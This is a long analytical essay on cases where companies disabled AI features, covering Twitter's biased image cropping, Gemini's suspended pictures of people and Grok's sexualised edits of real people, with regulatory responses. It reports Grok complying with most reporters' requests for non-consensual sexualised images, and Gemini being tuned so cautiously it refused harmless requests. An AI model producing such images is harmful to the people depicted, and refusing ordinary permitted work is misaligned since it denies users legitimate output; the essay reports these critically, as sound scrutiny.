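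The rule on smiles makes the same distinction as Google's proposed replacement labels, and it may leave a loophole in the ban. A call centre could record how often each employee smiles and let a manager decide who seems unhappy. The software would not infer an emotion, but the employee would be little better off. A regulator might still object if the employer had clearly bought the system to judge moods.

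Elsewhere, the choice remains largely with companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the Act does not prohibit all emotion recognition, so this article would not stop a shop from using cameras to gauge how customers react to a display.

The EU appears to have kept the ban in its first major revision of the Act, the Digital Omnibus. Parliament approved the revision in June 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes it as simplifying compliance while keeping the law's main provisions. EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June.

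The revision delayed some compliance duties and eased others for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. It also extended the Act's restrictions to non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the EU had only gained time.

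## Twitter's automatic image cropping: measured, then removed

When Microsoft retired its gender label, customers lost an output they were paying for. Twitter (now X) users lost less in 2021, when the company stopped automatically cropping most of their pictures and showed them in full instead.

### How the software cropped a picture

Twitter cropped photo previews to a uniform shape so that users could see more posts at a glance. At first it used a face detector to choose which part of a photo to keep, but the detector often missed faces and sometimes found them where there were none, according to Twitter's *Smart Auto Cropping of Images*.

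In 2018 Twitter replaced the detector with a saliency model, which predicts how likely people are to look at each part of a picture. Such models learn from eye-tracking experiments, which show that people tend to look at faces, text, animals and areas of high contrast. The existing models were too slow for millions of uploads a day, so engineers trained a smaller network to imitate them and removed the parts of it that took a lot of computing but added little accuracy. *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning* (2018) reports a tenfold gain in speed with no loss of accuracy.

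Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) describe in *Image Cropping on Twitter* how the company turned these predictions into a crop. The model scored a grid of points across the picture, and the software trimmed the height or width to keep the highest-scoring point in view. If the left and right halves had nearly the same scores, the software kept the centre instead. In most pictures of two people standing far apart, the preview therefore showed whoever had the highest-scoring point, even if the margin was small.

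### The tests of September 2020

On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted a picture about Zoom failing to recognise a Black colleague's face. The Irish Times' *Twitter apologises for its ‘racist’ image cropping algorithm* reports that Twitter's preview of the picture showed only Madland.

The next day the programmer Tony Arcieri posted two tall images with Barack Obama at one end, the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other and blank space between them. The men swapped places in the second image, but both previews showed McConnell. *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?* (Höppner, 2020) reports that changing the colour of their ties made no difference, but inverting the colours of the whole picture made the preview show Obama. Another user got a preview showing Obama by choosing a photo in which his smile had more contrast, according to PetaPixel's *Twitter’s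 Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020). When Höppner's news organisation, DW, tried a pair of footballers and a pair of actors, the crop hid the white man both times.

Testing one pair of photos many times reveals little about other pairs. Vinay Prabhu, who had co-written the audit of Tiny Images, quickly tried 92 different pairs. The preview showed the Black person in 52 and the white person in 40. In January 2021 three students in Bern, Hug, Hunziker and Scheuner, tested 30 pairs of computer-generated faces. They report in *Twitter apparently fixed their picture cropping* that Twitter cropped to the lighter face in 14 pairs, to the darker face in 14, and inconsistently in two.

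Neither test was large enough to rule out a moderate bias. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way for 92 pairs and about 19 for the 28 consistent ones.

Twitter's own test before the launch had the same weakness. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes 200 trials for each comparison of white faces with Black, Indian or Asian ones, and of men with women. The company found no bias, and later conceded that it should have published the method. With 200 trials, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. If the true split were 54 to 46, the test would detect it only about one time in five.

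### The 2021 study

Yee and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, repeated the test on a larger scale. They collected photos of 2,788 celebrities (1,348 Black men, 621 Black women, 606 white men and 213 white women). For each comparison, they drew one photo at random from each of two groups, joined them side by side and recorded which person had the top point. They did this 10,000 times for each of the six pairs of groups.

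Demographic parity, the standard they used, requires the crop to land on each group about equally often. Formally, group *a* is at a disadvantage to group *b* if

P(top point on *a*) / P(top point on *b*) ≤ 1 − *ε*,

where *ε* is the shortfall the tester is willing to tolerate.

| Comparison | Share of pairings with the top point on the first group | Ratio of second group to first |
|---|---|---|
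| Women and men | 58% | 0.72 |
| White and Black people | 54% | 0.85 |
| White women and Black women | 57% | 0.75 |
| White men and Black men | 52% | 0.92 |
| White women and Black men | 63.5% | 0.57 |

The researchers give a margin of error of one point, but this accounts only for the random choice of pairings. The 10,000 pairings reused the same photos, so each white woman appeared about 47 times in every comparison that involved her group. A rough margin based on the number of people is 4.5 points for women and 3 points for men. The seven-point gap between white and Black women exceeds this margin, but the two-point gap between the men could be due to which photos happened to be in the collection.

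Contrast may explain some of the racial gap. When Yee and colleagues scored each photo separately and then compared the top scores, the gap shrank for women and reversed for men. Joining two photos changes the background each face appears against. Most backgrounds in the collection were dark, which makes lighter skin stand out, whereas Prabhu had used white ones. The researchers call this explanation speculative and add that it would not excuse the result. They did not check whether the people in the eye-tracking experiments had looked more at white faces.

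Always using the highest score amplified small differences. If one face scores 0.50 and another 0.49, the preview shows the first face every time someone posts the picture. A rule that chose between them in proportion to their scores would show the second face almost half the time. Yee and colleagues call this effect argmax bias, after the mathematical term for the input that gives the highest value. It is worst for widely shared pictures, because every preview shows the same person.

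Some users had also complained that the software cropped pictures of women to their bodies. The researchers examined 100 tall photos of women and 100 of men, and found that at most three in each group were cropped away from the head. In those cases, the point the software scored highest was on something like a number on a sports shirt.

That result depended heavily on the choice of photos. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane ran Twitter's software on 336 full-length photos of women at red-carpet events, with company logos behind them. The software cropped 138 of the photos (41%) to the body, usually because the highest-scoring point was on a logo or an accessory. They chose this setting because it had produced the complaints, so 41% is not an estimate for ordinary photos. But it shows that the fault could be common in one setting despite a measured rate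 of three in 100.

### Whether the critics overstated the bias

Across the celebrity photos, the software cropped out the Black person in 54% of pairings, only four points more than chance, whereas the viral posts gave the impression that it nearly always did so. Someone who posted a few mixed pictures could not have noticed a four-point difference.

The gap was much wider in the format of the viral posts. Prabhu and colleagues built 3,000 tall images with the same dimensions as Arcieri's, using standardised portraits with neutral expressions. They also ran these images through cropping software from Google and Apple.

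| 500 images of each pair | Twitter | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| White woman : Black woman | 409 : 91 | 180 : 209 | 104 : 396 |
| White man : Black man | 294 : 206 | 128 : 265 | 137 : 363 |
| White woman : white man | 351 : 149 | 119 : 287 | 183 : 317 |

Google's figures don't add up to 500 because some of its crops landed on the blank space in the middle.

In tall pictures with two distant faces, where a crop has to hide somebody, Twitter's crop favoured white women over Black women four times out of five. How often users posted such pictures is unknown. The critics were wrong if they meant that the crop almost always favoured white people. In his separate *Critique on "Image Cropping on Twitter"*, Prabhu faults the company for not testing the viral image or the many bad crops that its users had already collected. The complaint is fair, because Twitter had better access to those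 posts than anyone.

The table also suggests that a repair would have been difficult. Switching to Apple's model, which kept the face in view in all the red-carpet photos, might have ended the body crops, but it would have reversed the racial gap instead of closing it. Prabhu and colleagues found that changing the lighting, background or proportions of the images could radically alter the results, and they warn that a company could choose conditions that made its software look fair. A convincing validation would have to cover the full range of pictures that people post.

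### Why Twitter stopped cropping

Yee and colleagues argue that even perfect parity would leave part of the harm in place. Cropping out a darker-skinned person means something different in a picture of software engineers than in a picture of criminals, but both crops count the same in a parity figure. A woman whose head is cropped out because of a number on her shirt is still harmed even if this happens equally often to men. The model also has no information about what the person posting the picture meant it to show.

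This is a good argument against letting the software choose the final crop, but Twitter could still have used the model to suggest a crop and let the user move it before posting. That is close to one of the mixed solutions the researchers mention. They also considered choosing the crop point at random in proportion to the scores, but the same picture could then look different each time. Averaging the top points might centre the preview on the gap between two people. Asking users to mark the most important point would give them full control, but it would add a step for people who don't care about the crop.

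Twitter chose to show the whole picture where it could, a direction it had settled on before it had the new measurements. Its chief design officer, Dantley Davis, wrote during the first weekend of complaints that the company should stop cropping, according to VentureBeat's *Apparent racial bias found in Twitter photo algorithm*. On 1 October 2020, Twitter promised to rely less on the model, while still saying that its tests had shown no bias.

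The company tried uncropped previews in March 2021. It introduced them for everyone on its phone apps on 5 May, according to Engadget's *Twitter is rolling out full-size image previews on mobile today* (2021). Users could now see how a picture would look before posting it. Two weeks later, Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) presented the study's results and concluded that cropping "is a decision best made by people".

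Twitter removed automatic cropping gradually. According to KRDO's *Twitter says its image-cropping algorithm was biased, so it’s ditching it*, in May 2021 the model was still cropping pictures on the website and in posts with several images. Twitter stopped cropping previews on the website on 10 November 2021, almost 14 months after Madland's post, but Engadget's *Twitter has stopped cropping image previews on the web, too* (2021) notes that posts embedded in other sites still had cropped pictures.

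Twitter's phone apps still had to crop very long or wide pictures, so they showed the centre. A centre crop can also hide people, but based on their position, not their appearance. With a centre crop, Arcieri's tall picture would presumably have shown only the blank space between the two men.

### The bias bounty

Between 30 July and 6 August 2021, Twitter offered prizes to anyone who could find further harms in the cropping model. Security teams had long paid outsiders to report software flaws, and Twitter described its contest as the industry's first for algorithmic bias.

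The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered faces to see what raised their scores and found that the model favoured slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine ones. Other prize-winning entries showed that it seldom selected people with white hair, favoured English over Arabic text in memes and gave higher scores to emojis with lighter skin. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* says the results suggest that many of these biases came from the eye-tracking data.

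A repair aimed at race and gender could have left the other faults in place. The 2021 study needed six pairwise comparisons for its four groups. Splitting each group in two by age, and again by disability status, would make 16 groups and 120 comparisons, each needing suitable photos.

Executives had to approve the contest, and the ethics team then had to satisfy the legal, security and marketing departments. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) reports that the chief technology officer's support helped, as did the code already being public. It was also easier for Twitter to invite criticism because it was already phasing out the model and would not have to fix whatever the entrants found. The contest still brought Twitter bad publicity. NBC News called the algorithm "racist" and "also ageist, ableist and Islamophobic" in one headline.

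Kayser-Bril, in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, praises the bounty's openness but points out that Twitter had chosen a relatively unimportant algorithm, which anyone could already test by posting pictures. Twitter received more than 30 entries and paid $7,000 in prizes, about two weeks' pay for a software engineer. A member of Twitter's ethics team said the company would have needed a year to find the same problems. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that awarding more points for harms that affected more people discouraged work on small groups such as transgender people.

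### What made removal cheap

Twitter could drop the model with little loss, mainly because people who post a picture are already looking at it and can crop it themselves if they dislike the preview. In photo search, by contrast, someone with thousands of unlabelled pictures would have to sort them by hand to replace a missing label. Showing the whole picture is also a safe default because it requires no judgement about faces, so Twitter needed no new accuracy tests, as with a blocked label.

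Without cropping, the timeline was less compact. TechRadar's *Twitter rolls out full-size image preview* reports that some users missed a popular kind of joke in which the preview hid the punchline, but that many artists and photographers were pleased because the crops had spoiled their work.

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, including the one against Twitter's cropping, and found that organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems. Organisations abandoned consumer products faster than systems that governments and others used on people who might not know about them. Twitter's users could see the bad crops and publish them within minutes. They also found that stand-alone products were easier to abandon than systems on which other processes depended. Twitter's crop was in between, because the timeline relied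 on previews of a predictable shape, but the company needed only a new layout to replace the crop.

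## Image generators: Gemini's pictures of people and Grok's edits of real people

People lose more when a company disables part of an image generator than they did when Twitter stopped cropping previews. They could still crop their own pictures, but few can make the images they request from a generator. In February 2024, Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from making pictures of people, and it restored the function over the following year. X and its sister company xAI took a narrower step in January 2026, after users of their chatbot Grok had made sexualised versions of photos of real people, including children. The companies restricted those edits on X and kept the rest of Grok's image generation.

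### Blocking a function that has no list of outputs

A generator makes a new picture for every request, so engineers have no list of outputs from which to delete the offensive ones. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, distinguishes between training that shapes the model's behaviour before release and filters that screen requests and pictures while people use it. A filter has to classify each request as allowed or forbidden, and it will get some of them wrong. Developers therefore need to test the accuracy of a block on a generative function, which they don't need to do when they block a label.

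A broad rule is easier to enforce than a narrow one. Software that blocks all pictures of people only has to detect whether a picture would show a person. Blocking edits that put real people in revealing clothing takes three checks: whether the photo shows a real person, whether the edit changes their clothes and whether the result is revealing. If each check were right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, all three would be right only about 86% of the time.

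Users also behave differently towards a generator. Hardly anyone uploads a photo hoping for an insulting label, so ordinary uploads are a fair sample for testing a label. But many of the people who asked Grok to undress someone wanted what the block was meant to stop, and they could try again after a refusal. A test on a random sample of requests would therefore underestimate how often determined users succeed.

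### Gemini's inaccurate pictures and the suspension

Google added image generation to Gemini at the start of February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. By 21 February, people were sharing historically inaccurate pictures it had produced. MobileSyrup (2024) reported that requests for German soldiers of the Nazi era had produced racially diverse groups, and that the software had added non-white people to pictures of figures such as the American Founding Fathers. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

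Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the decision the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to avoid faults seen in earlier generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted a request for football players, or for someone walking a dog, to produce a range of people. The tuning did not account for requests that clearly called for a particular group. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless requests.

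Google could not have repaired the first fault by removing the tuning, because a request for football players might then have produced people of only one ethnicity. The software had to vary the people it showed unless the context settled who they should be. Many requests fall in between, such as one for a medieval European market, which should mostly show white people, but not necessarily only white people. Repairing the second fault meant refusing fewer requests, which risked letting through the violent or sexual pictures that the caution was meant to prevent.

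Raghavan described Gemini's app as separate from Google's underlying models, which suggests that the fault lay in the tuning rather than in Imagen 2. The block on pictures of people was much wider than the fault, since it covered requests for a dog walker as well as for a soldier. Like Facebook when it removed all its topic prompts in 2021, Google did not have to predict which other requests would go wrong.

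Google presented the suspension as temporary from the start. Raghavan promised significant improvement and "extensive testing" before the function returned, but gave no date or acceptable error rate. He also declined to promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results. Google was therefore aiming to reduce the number of bad pictures, which is much easier than eliminating them.

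### The return in stages

Google brought back pictures of people six months later, in August 2024. It gave all Gemini users a new model, Imagen 3, but at first only paying subscribers could use it to generate people, and only in English. Google's *New in Gemini* called this an early access version and said the company had worked on technical improvements, "improved evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises and clear product principles".

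Google said it had used evaluation sets, which are fixed sets of test requests, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad results. It did not say how many requests it had tested, what they covered, what score it required or what score Gemini achieved. It also did not mention historical pictures, so it is not certain that engineers repeated the requests that had failed in February, though it would be strange if they had not.

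Google still did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, pictures of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. It warned that not every picture would be perfect and said it would listen to early users as it widened access.

Starting with subscribers gave Google a smaller group in which to find mistakes and gave people a reason to subscribe. TechRadar reported in *Google Gemini’s new AI image generator just rolled out to everyone* that free users would need a $19.99-a-month plan to generate people, and called this limitation "annoying". Google next added people generation to Gmail, Docs and its other office software, then began to open it to free users, according to 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*. Ryan dates that last step to February 2025, a year after the suspension, and says it began with US users who had the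 app in English.

The Next Web's *Google makes Gemini’s personalized image generation free for all US users* describes a 2026 feature that makes pictures using a person's Gmail, Google Photos and other data. It is open to eligible Americans aged 13 or over. The use of Google Photos suggests that the pictures show the user or their family. If they do, Google has loosened its 2024 rule on identifiable people.

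### Grok and the sexualised edits

Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, where users could request a picture by mentioning Grok in a public reply. In August 2025 xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult content to Grok's own website. According to AI Forensics, requests on X to undress people in photographs grew during December. On 28 December an apology for sexualised images of two young girls appeared on Grok's account.

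The Decoder dates the flood of such pictures to 31 December, after Musk used Grok to make an image of himself in a bikini and shared it, but it had probably begun earlier. AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that Grok posted on X between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for content. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women. Users could get such images with plain requests, without having to get around any safeguard.

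The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, some 23,000 of them of children. It based the estimate on a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period, and classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, including 101 of children. Allowing for sampling error alone, the number of sexualised images of children could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000.

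The larger figure covers more than images of people undressed against their will. The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* explains that CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would cover Musk's picture of himself. But AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts, so many of the requests were probably about someone else's photo.

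CCDH estimated that Grok was making about 270,000 sexualised images a day. At that rate, even a filter that stopped 99% of them would have let through 2,700 a day.

### Three responses in twelve days

On 2 January the French government accused Grok of producing "clearly illegal" content, as Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported. X first responded officially a day later, blaming the people who made the requests. It threatened to suspend their accounts but announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

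X then limited image generation to paying subscribers, on 8 January according to The Decoder and 9 January according to AI Forensics. Verified accounts had made 22% of the images before the change and made virtually all of them afterwards. If those accounts had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the number of images would have dropped by more than three quarters. Subscribers could still make the same pictures, and AI Forensics objected that X had made money from the restriction instead of removing the capability.

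On 14 January X announced that it had taken technical measures against "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) notes that the restriction also covered premium subscribers. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that X banned these edits everywhere but blocked users from generating new images of real people in revealing clothing only where such images were illegal. In a country where they were legal, X's announced rules could therefore forbid a user to edit a politician's photo to show them in a bikini but allow the user to generate a similar picture from scratch.

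### What testers found afterwards

The restrictions reduced the share of images from Grok's account on X that showed people in minimal clothing. AI Forensics found that this share was below 10% on 13 and 14 January, compared with about half at the turn of the year. A paywall reduces the number of images but shouldn't change this share much, unless subscribers request different kinds of images. X had therefore probably restricted what Grok would generate by the time it announced the new measures.

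Grok still often complied with direct requests. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced them for 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok the person in the photo was vulnerable. Two weeks later, it complied with 29 of 43 requests.

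That is a fall from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Reuters drew no conclusion from it. The 24 failures over both rounds are also poor evidence of a working block, because only seven included a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases Grok gave a generic error, did not respond or showed a different person. Reuters put the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time, so refusing them was evidently possible with existing technology.

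AI Forensics measured what users made in public on X, while Reuters measured how Grok responded to people who set out to get a forbidden picture. The two sets of results are compatible, because a block can greatly reduce the number of forbidden pictures made in public and still fail to stop people who try to get one.

Grok's separate app and website had weaker limits. PBS reported in January that the new measures had not stopped the stand-alone app, Grok Imagine, from making explicit images. Euronews (2026) covered an AI Forensics analysis of 2,000 conversations with Grok, dated 19 January, in which the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. AI Forensics does not explain in its brief how it chose the conversations, so the result shows that Grok would still produce such content, but not how often people used it to do so.

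In April NBC News found dozens of sexualised AI images of real women that users had posted to X over the previous month. In June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the companies removed them after Wired asked about them. Some of the pictures on the website may have predated the restrictions. The reporters also found far fewer images than CCDH's 3 million, but they did not count every image.

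Meanwhile, xAI made Grok a better photo editor. In July, the Ukrainian report *Grok Imagine навчився переодягати людей та малювати мерч* (Дорошенко) described new tools, including one that changes what people in a photo are wearing. In August, *Grok научился менять картинки почти без следов правки* (Antipov, 2026) reported a new model that changes parts of an existing picture more precisely and keeps details consistent between edits. These features are useful for ordinary pictures, but they also widen the range of edits the restriction has to cover.

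A test in October suggests that a narrow rule can leave out a lot. The Guardian asked chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026). ChatGPT and Grok did so. Gemini first refused, citing consent, but later in the test produced a version without it. The picture did not show a real person, and bare hair is not "revealing clothing" in X's sense. AI Forensics had argued in January that the same edit to a real woman's photo would be abusive, and that rules about sexual content would miss it.

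### What regulators did

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, two days before X announced its restrictions on edits. Malaysia and the Philippines, which had also blocked Grok, later lifted their blocks. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, welcomed the announcement but kept open the investigation it had started on 12 January. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

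American officials responded mostly with letters. Three senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, and 35 state attorneys general asked xAI how it would prevent such images. California's attorney general opened an investigation and ordered the companies to stop.

Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom found xAI outside its jurisdiction on 3 February, which left only X. Ofcom then announced its own audit of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts that its researchers controlled. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open on 14 October. By then Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and had made no finding against the company.

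The European Union's case has been just as slow. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service, as the Act requires of the largest platforms. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The Commission had not decided the case by early December.

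X's restrictions worked best where these regulators had power. The more explicit material remained on Grok's own website and apps, which AI Forensics considered outside the Digital Services Act. Fear of fines may explain the difference, but publicity may also explain it, because anyone could see Grok's replies on X while most conversations elsewhere were private.

The AI Act's new ban on non-consensual intimate deepfakes took effect on 2 December 2026 and applies directly to AI systems. Companies may not offer a system in the EU without adequate safeguards against making such images or child sexual abuse material (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs another law when it has not yet enforced the existing one. In her view, X should have assessed Grok, whether as part of X or as a related system. If AI Forensics is right that the older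 law did not cover Grok's website, the new ban closes that gap. Regulators will still have to decide how often a safeguard may fail before it is no longer adequate.

### The two blocks compared

| | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Suspended about three weeks after launch, a day or so after the pictures spread widely | Paywall 11 or 12 days after the apology of 28 December, limits on edits after 17 days |
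| What the company blocked | All pictures of people | Revealing edits of real people on X, plus some new pictures in some countries |
| Source of pressure | Public ridicule and criticism | Public criticism, national blocks and official investigations |
| Return | After six months for subscribers, about a year for free users | Ordinary editing never stopped, and X still prohibited undressing people in April 2026 |

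The difference in speed probably has more to do with who wanted the pictures than with engineering. Few users would have defended Gemini's mistake, since it embarrassed Google and produced pictures they had not asked for. Grok's users were getting the edits they requested, and the harm fell on the women and children in the photos. xAI had also made adult content a selling point a few months earlier. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, so xAI may have lacked the staff to deal with the problem.

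The breadth of each block affected how much pressure the company faced to do further work. Google's block took a popular function from everyone, so Google was worse off each month it went without a repair. X's block left nearly all of Grok's ordinary uses in place, and most users would not have noticed whether xAI made it more reliable. Pressure to improve it had to come from others, mainly reporters who repeated the tests.

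### Demand or ease of repair

Demand is the obvious explanation for why Google let Gemini generate people again, though the evidence is indirect. People are among the most common subjects of pictures, and Google could charge for generating them. Neither was true of gorillas, and Google Photos still blocked that label after eight years. But Google may have started with Gemini's subscribers either to earn money from them or because starting with a small group was safer.

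Ease of repair could also explain why Google brought back Gemini's pictures of people. The fault was in tuning that Google had added, and a tester could usually see at a glance whether a picture of a German soldier was wrong. Google could also accept more mistakes. If it was willing to tolerate one embarrassing picture in 1,000 requests, about 3,000 test requests without a failure would have been enough, far fewer than the gorilla label would need.

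Google took six months to restore a function that many users wanted, which is a long time if it only needed to adjust the tuning, and it brought the function back with a new model instead of the old one. The repair may have been harder than Raghavan's account implies, or Google may have held the function back for the launch of Imagen 3.

Demand seems to explain why Google did the work at all, but which pictures it restored seems to depend more on the harm that remaining errors could do. Google still excluded minors in August 2024, although plenty of parents would have liked pictures with children in them. A mistake in a picture of a child could be far worse than a soldier of the wrong ethnicity. X also restricted edits that its users had been requesting in enormous numbers.

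Google could settle much of this with figures it has not published, such as how many requests involved people before the suspension, how many subscribers it lost or gained, and how often Gemini failed in February and in August. The date a repaired version first passed Google's tests would be especially useful. If it passed in April, the repair was easy and Google chose to wait, whereas a first pass in August would mean Google restored the function as soon as it could.

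Outsiders could have measured the improvement. That autumn, Ahmed and Doyle repeated their spring tests of fake election images on six generators and found real improvement at only one company (*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, 2026). Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison of Gemini's historical pictures from before the suspension and after the return.

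## Why a blocked label stays blocked

Gemini's pictures of people came back within a year, but most of the other outputs that companies disabled seem to have stayed off.

| Case | What the company disabled | Could it measure the error? | How much users wanted the output | Who saw the error | Did the output return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr, 2015 | Some automatic tags | Common errors yes, very rare ones no | Little | Photographers and visitors to their pages | Unknown |
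| Google Photos, 2015 | "Gorilla", later all monkeys and apes | Only with a very large test | Little for "gorilla", more for "monkey" | One user, then the public | Not by May 2023 |
| Google Cloud Vision, 2020 | "Man" and "woman" | Only against how other people see someone | Some developers relied on the labels | Developers | No return reported |
| Facebook, 2021 | Topic prompts on videos | Unknown | Little | People who had watched the video | Unknown |
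| Twitter, 2021 | Automatic cropping of most pictures | Yes, but the result depended on the test pictures | Little | Users who posted pictures | No return reported |
| Microsoft Face, 2022 | Emotion and gender labels | Gender partly, emotion hardly | Customers paid for them | Customers and outside researchers | Not for customers |
| Gemini, 2024 | All pictures of people | Yes, with sample requests | A great deal | Users who asked for the pictures | Yes, in stages over a year |
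| Grok on X, 2026 | Revealing edits of real people | Yes, with test requests | A great deal, among some users | Anyone reading the replies | X still banned them in April 2026 |

Google could test a repaired Gemini with a modest number of requests, and many users wanted the function back. Neither condition alone was enough to bring a function back. Twitter could measure its cropping errors, but few people missed the crops. Many X users wanted Grok's edits, but the edits harmed the people in the photos. Eight cases are too few to separate the effect of demand from that of easy testing. All eight also became public, so the sample would miss a company that quietly restored a label after a few weeks.

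Someone at the company still has to propose restoring a label, and someone else has to agree. Either may have reasons to keep it blocked, even if restoring it would benefit the company.

### What each party gains and loses

An engineer handling a complaint can block the label with a small change that can end the emergency the same day. Repairing the classifier may take months and still fail. A successful repair improves search for an animal that few users look for.

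The approver, the person or committee that must consent to a change before it reaches users, has even less to gain. Hardly anyone will thank the approver for making a search for gorillas work. If the restored label appears on a picture of a Black person, journalists will ask who allowed it, and the 2015 scandal will show that the company knew the risk.

Restoring a blocked label slightly improves the company's product but puts its reputation at risk. Users regain a search term that most of them never type. The people whom an error would insult gain little from the label and risk the most harm.

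The table below models these interests with invented numbers. Each row has its own scale, so only the ratio of gain to loss within a row matters. Keeping the block is scored as zero for everyone.

| Party | Gain from a year without a public error | Loss if an error becomes public | Restoring pays if the yearly chance of a public error is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Company | 10 | 200 | 4.8% |
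| Public, including the people insulted | 30 | 300 | 9.1% |

If *q* is the chance of a public error in a year, *G* the gain and *L* the loss, restoring the label pays when (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qL*, which means when

*q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

At a yearly chance of 0.5%, all three parties would restore the label. At 3%, the approver would keep the block, although the company and the public would be better off without it. At 7%, only the public would gain from restoring the label, and at 20%, all three would be better off with the block.

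We can compare these chances with the earlier Google Photos example, which assumed 600 million photos of people a day. If one wrong label in 1,000 becomes a news story, an error rate of one in a billion would mean about 219 errors a year and about a 20% chance of a story. A rate of one in 10 billion would mean about 22 errors and about a 2% chance, which is low enough for the company and the public but too high for the approver.

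Whether the public gains from restoring the label depends heavily on how much weight the insult gets. If the public's loss is 3,000 instead of 300, its break-even point falls to about 1%, the same as the approver's. An approver who only wanted to stay out of trouble would then be making the right decision. The model also leaves out the harm from wrong labels that never reach the news, so restoring the label is somewhat worse for the public than the table suggests.

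A bigger reward would change the approver's choice. If the credit rose from 1 to 10, the approver would accept a risk of up to 9%. Something like this may have happened with Gemini, since whoever let it generate pictures of people again could take credit for a feature that helped sell subscriptions.

Interviews with practitioners give direct evidence for two parts of the model, the lack of much credit for fairness work and the fear of bad publicity. The amount of blame an approver would face is a guess. Nobody seems to have published an interview with someone who decided whether to lift a block like Google's.

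### Who owns fairness work and who gets credit for it

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on commercial machine-learning products and surveyed another 267. Most interviewees said their employers did not generally reward them for work on fairness. In the survey, 21% said their team gave fairness "a lot" or "a great deal" of priority, and 36% said it gave none.

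Fairness work often had no clear owner. Rakova et al. (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. Eleven did this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and one practitioner said that many volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews. Another said that staff who raised a fairness problem ran into the question "Whose job is this?"

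Organisations in that study acted mostly when "catastrophic media attention" or falling tolerance in the press forced them to. This helps to explain why a block lasts, since removing the label stops the headlines and with them the company's main reason to pay for a repair. Some interviewees won support for their work by asking managers what would happen if the news organisation ProPublica found out about a fault. The same question would give managers a reason not to switch a blocked label back on.

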